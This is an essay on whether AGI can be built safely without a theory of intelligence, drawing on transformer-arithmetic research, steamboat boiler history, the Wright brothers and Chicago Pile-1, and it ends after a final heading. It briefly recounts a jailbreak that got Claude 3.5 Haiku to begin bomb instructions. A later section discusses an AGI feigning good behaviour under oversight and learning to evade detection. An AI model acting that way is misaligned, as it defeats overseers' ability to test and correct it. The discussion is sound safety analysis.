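# Whether AGI can be built, and built safely, without a theory of intelligence

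## What it would mean to understand intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, defined it as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence that humans have. He added that nobody can yet say exactly what general intelligence is. It includes memory and some kind of planning, but how the parts combine is an open question. Researchers disagree about whether people can build AGI, or build it safely, without a theory of intelligence.

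Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic, using up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers start with random weights, feed the network an example, measure how far its output is from the desired output (the error, or loss), shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure determines what the finished network computes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the result as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

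Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Ngo's shorthand for it is obedience, meaning that an aligned system carries out the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next one. He uses "misaligned" to mean, roughly, that a system seeks power over the world for itself.

### Building AGI and building it safely

A researcher can think that AGI can be built without a theory of intelligence but that building it safely might require one. Ngo comes close to this view. He told Filan that neural networks have improved for about 70 years as people gave them more computing power, with relatively few big changes of method, and that continuing this way could plausibly lead to AGI. But he also said the core of the safety problem is that "we don't understand what we're doing" when we build these systems, at least compared with building an aeroplane or a rocket.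 Engineers could in principle experiment until they did understand, but Ngo worries that with a technology this powerful they might have only months or years to do so.

Language models already provide small examples for the questions of building AGI and making it safe. Nobody programmed arithmetic into Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but through training on text it learned to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Anthropic also wanted the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. When its researchers gave the model a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and had it put the letters together and act on the result, it began to produce instructions and refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence. Anthropic traced the failure partly to internal mechanisms that favour grammar and consistency. The company could build a model that refuses in ordinary cases without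 knowing in advance where the refusal would fail.

### A parable about adding machines

Addition can illustrate what it might mean to understand intelligence, because people understand addition completely. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later became the main center for research seeking a theory of intelligence before AGI arrives.

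He imagined people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Experts build their calculators by typing in individual addition facts for numbers up to a hundred, so "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error message. The best experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. Everybody has a proposal, but none of the proposals involves finding out what addition is. Some people want to enter more facts, and others want a machine that learns from watching apples or reading the Web. One speaker recommends neural networks because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". Others favor evolution, brain scanning or more computing power.

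Yudkowsky meant the parable as a picture of AI research. He concluded that people should be wary of assertions they could not regenerate from their own knowledge, and of working around a basic confusion when they could remove it. His historical evidence was Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, a mathematical way of representing which facts bear on which. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglar less likely. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics to imitate this sort of reasoning. On Yudkowsky's account, Pearl's insight explained why ordinary logic was the wrong tool and replaced these special logics. This is a fair example of an insight succeeding where workarounds had failed, but it does not establish that a similar insight would explain intelligence.

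*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a reply by an admirer of the essay, grants that the essay aged badly, because language models came to work by learning from a huge amount of internet text. The reply also identifies the flaw in the essay's analogy between intelligence and arithmetic. Learning to read would be an absurd way for a machine to learn to add, because arithmetic does not include language or the ability to generalise from examples. Intelligence includes both, so learning to read may be a sensible way for a machine to become intelligent. The analogy would hold only if intelligence had a simple core from which its other abilities follow. The reply says that Yudkowsky probably believed this, and that it may still be true.

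### Four kinds of understanding

People in this debate use "understanding" for at least four things. All four have a counterpart in addition.

| Kind of understanding | What a person who has it can do | The matching question about addition |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of intelligence | Give a general account of reasoning, learning and goal pursuit from which one could design a mind or predict one | What is a sum, and what procedure finds it? |
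| Theory of learning | Say what a training process will produce, given the data, the network and the objective | Why would training on worked sums produce that procedure? |
| Mechanistic understanding | Describe the computation that a particular trained network performs | What does this network do with the digits? |
| Behavioural knowledge | State regularities in what a system does, from tests, without knowing why | On which sums does it go wrong, and how often? |

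**The theory.** Two rules define addition for whole numbers: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* plus the number after *b* equals the number after *a* + *b*. They fix the right answer for every pair of numbers, but as a procedure they amount to counting up by ones, which is hopeless for long numbers. The carrying algorithm taught at school is fast. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two digits in column i and cᵢ for the carry coming in, with c₀ = 0. The answer digit sᵢ and the outgoing carry cᵢ₊₁ follow from

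aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 10·cᵢ₊₁

where sᵢ lies between 0 and 9. A column can total at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. To see that the method is right, multiply the line for column i by 10ⁱ and add up all the lines. Each carry appears once on the left and once on the right, so the carries between columns cancel, and what remains says that the answer (with any last carry as its leading digit) equals *a* + *b*. The proof covers numbers of every length, including lengths nobody has tried.

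People hope a theory of intelligence would hold beyond the cases already tested, and an experiment with small language models shows the value of this for addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote exact addition directly into the weights of small Qwen models. The agent could run a model only on sums of up to 12 digits; for longer ones it saw only accuracy scores. In all ten official sessions, the altered model got all 3,000 test sums right, at lengths from 1 to 30 digits. When one of the models was instead lightly retrained on the same practice material, it lost accuracy as the numbers grew, although according to the paper, better training methods exist for this purpose.

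Training examples alone do not determine which rule a network learns. Many rules agree with ordinary addition on all sums of up to five digits and differ from it at six. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), the accuracy of a small network with a standard way of marking positions dropped drastically when the sums went from five digits to six. A theory of learning would let us predict which of these rules a network will learn.

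*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes an answer for transformers, the network design behind modern language models. It uses a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can easily compute. The paper conjectures that a transformer will probably handle longer problems than it trained on if three conditions hold: a single transformer could solve the task at every length, a short program in this language expresses the solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere. Ordinary addition is hard to express in this language, which allows no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A model that writes its answer from left to right also needs the leading digit before it has worked through the carries. When Zhou and colleagues changed the format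 of the sums so that a short program existed, networks trained from scratch did generalise to longer ones. The conjecture therefore guided a successful intervention, but it covers only small, well-defined tasks. Zhou and colleagues call it phenomenological, meaning that it predicts when training will succeed but leaves open what the trained weights do.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) takes apart a one-layer transformer trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the network uses three components rather than the school method. One adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or totals exactly 9, and a third checks for a carry one column further right. A last stage combines the three results. Disabling the component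 that adds the column's own digits raised the error on simple sums from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

A network that uses so few columns should fail when a carry has to travel far. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the carry from the tens does the same to the hundreds. The analysis predicted failures on such sums, and experiment confirmed them. The network did well on 45 + 55 but badly on 445 + 555. Such sums are rare enough that failing on them barely changes an average score.

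Other networks add differently. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found the addition algorithm taught in school in small two-layer transformers, which compute digit sums mostly in one layer and carries in the next. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a method that handles long chains of carries by labelling each column "carries", "does not carry" or, if it totals 9, "uncertain".

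There is no agreed account of how large language models add. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence for separate circuits for each digit position, contrary to an earlier proposal that models rely on a "bag of heuristics". These studies examined different models with different tools, so more than one could be right. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude described carrying the one, which is what people write when they explain addition. Anthropic, which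 produced the first study, also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

**What tests reveal.** *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studied models only by their answers. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a hundred sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from mishandling a carry in a column that totals exactly 9 or 10. The carrying errors roughly follow a formula. If a model slips on each such column independently with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 such columns, so a model with a *p* of 2 per cent would get about 74 per cent of those sums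 right. The formula fitted several models closely, but not all.

So behavioural knowledge can be quantitative and predictive even when the mechanism is unknown. It can also suggest repairs. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run short programs removed most of its addition errors, and nobody had to know how the network adds. The remaining errors came from runs in which the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its output. But addition is an easy case because anyone with a calculator can check the answers, and there is no comparable way to check whether an AI system is pursuing what its developers intend.

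### How strong the claim is

"You need to understand intelligence" can mean that every attempt without understanding will fail, that such an attempt might succeed but is much more likely to go wrong, or only that understanding saves time and money without affecting whether the attempt succeeds. One success without understanding would refute the first claim. It would not refute the second, which can only be tested against a record of many attempts, and nobody has such a record for AGI.

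*Artificial Addition* makes the strong claim about building AGI: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Yudkowsky had compared AI researchers to people who shoot blindfolded at a distant target, and one reader commented under the post that a blind shot is still more likely to hit than no shot. Another replied that AGI is a William Tell target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. On that view, a theory of intelligence is necessary for building AGI safely but not for building it at all, and much of the later debate has taken this form.

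The strength of the claim can also depend on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows yet. Ngo told Filan that if alignment is hard enough, looking inside networks, or something equally powerful, is necessary, but that people may manage without it if alignment is easier.

The main camps differ in what kind of understanding they mean and how much they think depends on it. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, want a theory of intelligence and consider safe AGI unlikely or even impossible without one. Those who work on prosaic AGI, Paul Christiano's term for AGI built from known techniques with no new ideas about how intelligence works, consider such a theory useful at most and rely on behavioural knowledge of how systems respond to training and supervision. Interpretability researchers seek a mechanistic understanding of what happens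 inside trained networks. They usually argue that it makes safety more likely, and some call it necessary for the most capable systems. Learning theorists want to predict what training will produce before anyone runs it, and generally claim that this would improve the odds of safety. Developers who rely on scale think a theory would be useful for building AGI but that behavioural knowledge is enough, especially knowledge of how performance grows with size, data and computing power.

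## Steam boilers and aeroplanes: machines that worked before their science

For about half a century, engineers built and ran high-pressure steam engines without a theory of heat. They knew a good deal about how the engines behaved, and the engines worked, but the boilers kept exploding. Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England developed the high-pressure engine around 1800. Physicists established thermodynamics, the theory of how heat turns into work, around 1850, and by then the standard engine of American river steamboats had kept the same basic form for about ten years.

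In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who specialises in safety, compared this history with the use of software in dangerous systems. She holds that accidents always increase when an invention gets ahead of its science, and that the extra risk lasts until science and engineering catch up. Steam boilers clearly fit the first claim. The second can be checked against historians' figures for American steamboats, though the answer depends on which science had to catch up.

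### The explosions

Some disasters had little to do with missing theory. A boiler blew up at Greenwich in 1803 after a labourer shut down its engine and left the safety valve closed. He was filling in for the boy who normally ran the engine, who had gone fishing for eels. The historian Richard Hills called the accident "the usual tale", as quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

Most of the evidence comes from the Mississippi and its tributaries. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) explains that boats there needed light, powerful engines to work against swift currents in shallow water. Eastern boats ran their boilers at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch, while western boats started at 50 to 125 and passed 200 by the mid-1850s. A steamboat captain counted 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths nationwide between 1818 and 1848. David Denault counted again in 1993 and found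 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period, about four-fifths of them on the western rivers.

Death tolls alone are a poor measure of safety, because traffic was growing so fast. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, therefore divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Travel rose from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860. The averages of their yearly rates are as follows.

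| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1830–34 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 1835–39 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 1840–44 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 1845–49 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 1850–52 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 1853–56 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 1857–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

Langlois and colleagues stress that boilers were getting safer long before effective regulation. The explosion rate fell by about three-quarters between the late 1820s and the early 1840s, but then barely changed for a decade. Deaths per mile rose slowly over that decade, as boats were getting larger and more crowded and each explosion tended to kill more people. Both rates dropped sharply after 1852, when Congress passed its second steamboat safety law.

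### What people knew about the causes

People regulated boilers before they could explain why boilers exploded. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel in 1817, which reached no definite conclusion about the cause but recommended rules anyway. By the 1830s, some people thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Others blamed electricity, or thought that cold water hitting red-hot iron flashed into a burst of steam.

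In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team ruled out the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. It also found that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. Its practical advice covered the quality of iron and the unreliable taps that engineers used to check the water level.

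The findings took a long time to reach the people who ran boilers. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Confusion about the causes persisted until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents distributed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. In 1860, Scientific American was still debating whether pumping water into an overheated boiler had destroyed the *Globe* at Chicago. Engineers could also be uninterested. According to a captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in 1850, its engineer had said that day that he understood his business and refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions.

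Steamboat crews knew that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, but they didn't know why. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire burning to save time at the landing. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler burst at or near the dock. The "doctor pump", which could feed the boiler while the boat stood still, removed this danger. It came into wide use in the years before 1852, along with glass water gauges and boiler ends made of wrought iron instead of cast iron.

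### Which knowledge reduced the explosions

Practical engineers increasingly set aside the search for a special cause. Whatever else went wrong, a boiler burst when the steam pulled on the iron harder than the iron could bear. Simple mechanics gives the size of that pull. Imagine slicing a cylinder of radius *r* in half lengthwise. For each inch of length, steam at pressure *p* pushes the halves apart with a force of 2*rp*, and two strips of wall, each of thickness *t*, hold them together. The stress σ in the metal is therefore

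σ = *pr* / *t*

A typical western boiler was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick, so the stress in the walls was 84 times the steam pressure. At 150 pounds per square inch of steam, that makes 12,600 pounds per square inch. Sound wrought iron could take roughly four times as much, but rivet holes, corrosion, bad iron and overheating used up that margin. Without any theory of heat, builders could widen it again by using thicker or better plate.

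The federal law of 1838 made little use of this knowledge. Congress passed it after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. It required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay.

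The law of 1852 required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which an inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The inspector didn't need to know whether the weakness came from rust, poor iron or a badly placed rivet. The law also required licences for engineers, plates stamped by quality, an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case. It capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch according to Langlois and colleagues, or 150 according to Bernhardt, who adds that inspectors in practice were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170.

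Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the laws' effects from the general trend, allowing for year, the age of the fleet and crowding. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. For the 1852 law, they projected the earlier trend over 1853 to 1860. The actual explosion rate was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853 and a little over half of it in 1860. They conclude that the 1852 law probably caused much of the drop, especially through the hydrostatic test. This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because the doctor pump and other improvements were spreading at nearly the same time and the model has only eight years of data after the law.

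Denault seems to have read the evidence differently a year earlier. Bernhardt reports that Denault, in his dissertation, found no proof that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and gave most of the credit to the government for spreading knowledge of the strength of materials. In practice these explanations overlap, because a hydrostatic test applies that knowledge to individual boilers.

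The government also tried a more scientific device, the Evans safety guard, which contained an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of overheating. The Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. But steam pressure tended to separate the alloy's ingredients, and in 1854 the supervising inspectors told local boards to make sure the alloy was not exposed to the pressure. Engineers called the device "humbug" and resented it for taking control of the machinery away from them, which contributed to its failure. Inspectors had quietly dropped it by the early 1860s.

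So the theory of heat deserves very little of the credit. Thermodynamics arrived after most of the early improvement, and people were still disputing what caused explosions after their number fell sharply in the 1850s. Most of the credit belongs to tests of materials, better equipment and inspection that used those tests. Operating rules probably helped, although nobody has separated their effect from the rest of the 1852 law, and liability has the weakest record. Leveson's claim holds if "science" includes blowing up boilers in a quarry and measuring the strength of iron, but not if it means that boilers had to wait for a general theory.

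### The Wright brothers measured first

Aeroplanes also flew before anyone had a full theory of wings, but the Wright brothers did not get there by guessing. Designers of their time calculated lift with a formula:

*L* = *k* · *S* · *V*² · *C*

Here *L* is the lift, *S* the wing's area, *V* the speed of the air, *C* a number for the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant for air pressure. The formula described how lift grows with area and speed, but *k* and *C* had to come from experiment. The Wrights took both values from earlier work, and their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected.

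They built a small wind tunnel that autumn and tested up to 200 model wings. Their balance set the lift on a model against the push of the same wind on flat plates, so *k* and *V* cancelled out and the reading depended on the wing alone. From their glider trials they also worked out that *k* was about 0.0033, not the accepted 0.005. The lower value explained part of the missing lift, and the shape of the wings explained much of the rest. The 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings based on the new measurements, and the brothers learned to control it in hundreds of glides over sand before they added an engine in 1903. About fifteen years later, Ludwig Prandtl published a mathematical theory of how a wing of limited length produces lift.

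The Wrights' method therefore fell between theory and trial and error. They could not have derived a good wing from first principles, but they had a formula they could trust to scale results from a small model to a full-sized wing, and they measured whatever the formula did not specify.

### How both sides in AI use these cases

People who expect AI to work without a theory often cite steam engines and aeroplanes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, did so in 2017 when another researcher likened machine learning to alchemy. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the same history to argue for theory. They point out that steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, and that early aeroplanes helped to motivate aerodynamics, which then made better aircraft possible. They expect neural networks to follow the same course. They also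 want the theory for safety, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

Congress regulated boilers successfully while the cause of explosions was still in dispute, so it did not need a complete explanation. But inspectors knew that pressure, the thickness and quality of the plate, and the water level mattered. Simon and colleagues hope a theory would identify the corresponding quantities for large neural networks, since there is no agreed list yet.

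Researchers who want understanding before construction prefer another example, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a university sports ground in 1942. It had no containment building, and high-school dropouts stacked the bricks. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it, and that visible safety procedures contributed very little.

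Fermi's understanding was quantitative. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons produces *k* times as many in the next, then after *n* generations there are *k*ⁿ times as many as at the start. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in the lift formula.) The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows without levelling off if *k* is above 1. Fermi took the pile to *k* = 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. If all neutrons appeared almost at once, as most do, those generations would pass in a second or so. But about 0.65 per cent appear seconds later, and as long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction cannot grow without them. The average generation then lasts around a tenth of a second, and the doubling takes about two minutes. Fermi announced in advance which withdrawal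 of the control rod would start the climb. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before he shut it down.

In an online exchange about slowing AI development, one participant argued that nearly every technology had serious, often lethal flaws in its first versions, and that people learn most by building and testing. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AGI that would work like the human brain, replied that Fermi had thought of control rods before there was a reactor to control. The participant answered that the idea was less than 1 per cent of the work, and that the rest was turning it into a working rod.

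Byrnes said he wouldn't be surprised if 90 per cent of the useful hours of safety work came at the very end, with powerful systems at hand, but he worried that AI has no equivalent of the control rod. He compared the situation to a Fermi who wants a rod that absorbs neutrons but knows of no material that does, while a company keeps making uranium easier to purify and builds piles of its own. Bigger piles wouldn't help that Fermi, who already has a problem to work on and mainly needs time. If Byrnes is right, people could gain more experience with capable systems without finding the idea that makes them controllable. His opponent thought such ideas already existed, for example in the layers of simpler controllers that some self-driving cars have, which take over when the main system meets an unfamiliar situation.

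### Whether people survive the failures and can try again

Steamboat boilers became safe over hundreds of explosions. Each explosion was terrible for the people nearby, but it ended quickly, and investigators could examine the wreck while other boats kept running. Because most western boats used the same basic engine, a lesson from one boiler usually applied to others. The Wrights could also repair a damaged glider and fly it again.

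Fermi had much less room for error. The essay on Chicago Pile-1 admits that he could have been wrong, as American weapon designers were in the Castle Bravo test, where a form of lithium they had thought inert tripled a hydrogen bomb's yield. A similar surprise in 1942 might have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. The essay considers the gamble perhaps worth taking in wartime, because failure could not have destroyed humanity.

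People can learn from many AI failures, as they did from boiler explosions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give instructions for a bomb, for example, Anthropic could study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system so capable that its first serious failure would kill everyone. If they are right that such a failure is likely, the steamboat record offers little reassurance, because nobody would be left to improve the rules. If dangerous abilities develop gradually and cause small failures first, people may be able to learn as the steamboat engineers did.

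Trying again also helps only if the next machine behaves like the last one. A uranium pile just below *k* = 1 only gets warm, and no amount of experience with it shows what happens just above. Some people would wait for scientists to agree on where the dangerous point lies. The essay replies that not knowing where it lies is a reason for more caution. This is sound if such a point exists. Physics gave Fermi a specific reason to expect one in uranium, but the comparison alone doesn't give us a reason to expect one in AI.

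### Whether the machine can act against its tests

A boiler cannot deliberately hide a weakness during a test. But the hydrostatic test used water and no fire, so it could not show what would happen if the water ran low and the iron overheated. The law had to deal with that danger separately.

Steamboat crews, on the other hand, did work against the safety equipment. Engineers weighted or disabled safety valves to get more power, sometimes because the current could wreck an underpowered boat. One captain, when a rival overtook him, jumped on the valve and swore he would beat the other boat or blow up. The locked valve of 1852 was a defence against the crew. It worked because the crew and the boiler were separate, so an inspector could lock the crew out.

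An AGI might work against the tests meant to check it. Byrnes describes a system with bad intentions that understands its situation and behaves well while people hold power over it, much as an adult imprisoned by eight-year-olds would stay friendly until they unlocked the door. Developers might also catch a less capable system deceiving them, try to train the behaviour away, and later find that they had taught it to avoid getting caught. More tests of the same kind would then produce more reassuring results without making the system safer. Byrnes considers it an open question whether training would produce such a system, and thinks disagreement about this is a large part of why some safety researchers are more optimistic than others.

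## Evolution, brain emulation and the claim that search cannot find a mind

Engineers designed steam engines without a theory of heat, but natural selection produced human minds with no designer at all. R. B. MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, thought this absurd. In 1868 he summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that "it is not requisite to know how to make" a flawless machine in order to produce one, and complained that Darwin had let "Absolute Ignorance" take the place of "Absolute Wisdom" (quoted in Dennett 2009).

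The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted the description and defended the theory. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he compared it with Alan Turing's idea that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of one of his books, gives his slogan for this as "competence without comprehension".

His two examples differ in a way that matters for AGI, because the people who designed the calculator comprehended arithmetic, while natural selection comprehended nothing about the brains it produced. The calculator shows only that a machine can work without comprehending what it does. Evolution suggests that the process that makes the machine doesn't need comprehension either.

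### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and human beings prove the same about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not very hard for evolution.
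3. If it was not very hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 relies on optimism about engineers, which needs evidence of its own. Someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind evolution.

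A more concrete way to get from evolution to engineering is to run evolution on a computer. Engineers would create many simulated brains, keep the ones that do best on some test, vary them at random and repeat. They wouldn't need to know how the brains they kept work.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers don't have to reinvent the living cell. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten covers the other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run 10⁹ times faster than life. If each simulated neuron costs *c* operations per second, the required speed is

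10²⁵ × 10⁹ × *c* = 10³⁴ × *c* operations per second

A very simple model of a neuron requires about 1,000 operations per second, which brings the total to 10³⁷ operations per second. The most detailed models Shulman and Bostrom considered require up to about 10¹⁰ per neuron, which brings the total to 10⁴⁴. They give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the least demanding models they list, at about one operation per second for each neuron, would put the lower end at 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would take about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

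Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the race between immune systems and parasites, and the energy a larger brain used often outweighed its benefit to the animal. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether avoiding this waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and they doubted that it would save enough to make the search feasible. Engineers would also have to know what to select for. One suggestion is to use intelligence tests that gradually get harder. Writing those tests takes some knowledge of intelligence, though much less than a theory.

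These figures can't be used to estimate how much computing it takes to train a neural network. Training calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, while natural selection can only choose among random variants. Language models have therefore made considerable progress with far less computing.

### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Premise 2 doesn't follow from the fact that we exist. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

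How strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If the only evidence is that a civilisation finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, its probability is 1 whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The ratio is therefore 1, so our existence favours neither hypothesis.

However, philosophers disagree about whether to reason from one's own existence in this way. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you are one of the people. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who exist, which leaves heads and tails equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

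Under the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary argument easily survives. If easy and hard evolution start out equally likely, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The same assumption would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, if you initially gave that idea any nonzero probability.

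The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, so evidence that it was not extremely hard to evolve must come from other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Complex learning and tool use later evolved independently in octopuses, crows and elephants. A crow named Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This convergent evolution makes it unlikely that the path from worm to crow was extremely hard.

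Shulman notes in slides on the subject that an extremely hard step may still lie between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or that the common ancestor may have had an unusually extendable brain by luck. Nervous systems evolved only once in Earth's history, so other lineages can't show how hard they were to evolve. An octopus might also think by methods that cannot grow into human intelligence, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. The lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, since humans occupied that niche and no other hominids remain.

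The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared fairly late in the Earth's habitable life. If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a planet stays habitable, it would probably have appeared much earlier on Earth. It would be a coincidence if the two times were typically about equal. Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, so few habitable planets would ever produce it.

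But there can't have been very many hard steps. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. When *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that succeed by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

If the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, humans arrived 80 per cent of the way through. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so as early as ours did (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). With fifty steps, the share would be about 1 in 70,000. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

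Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. This seems right, especially if the difficult part of building AGI corresponds to what happened after nervous systems appeared. But the argument is only about building a mind. Nobody specified what humans should want, so evolution is not an example of a search producing a mind with the intended goals.

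### Copying a brain instead of designing one

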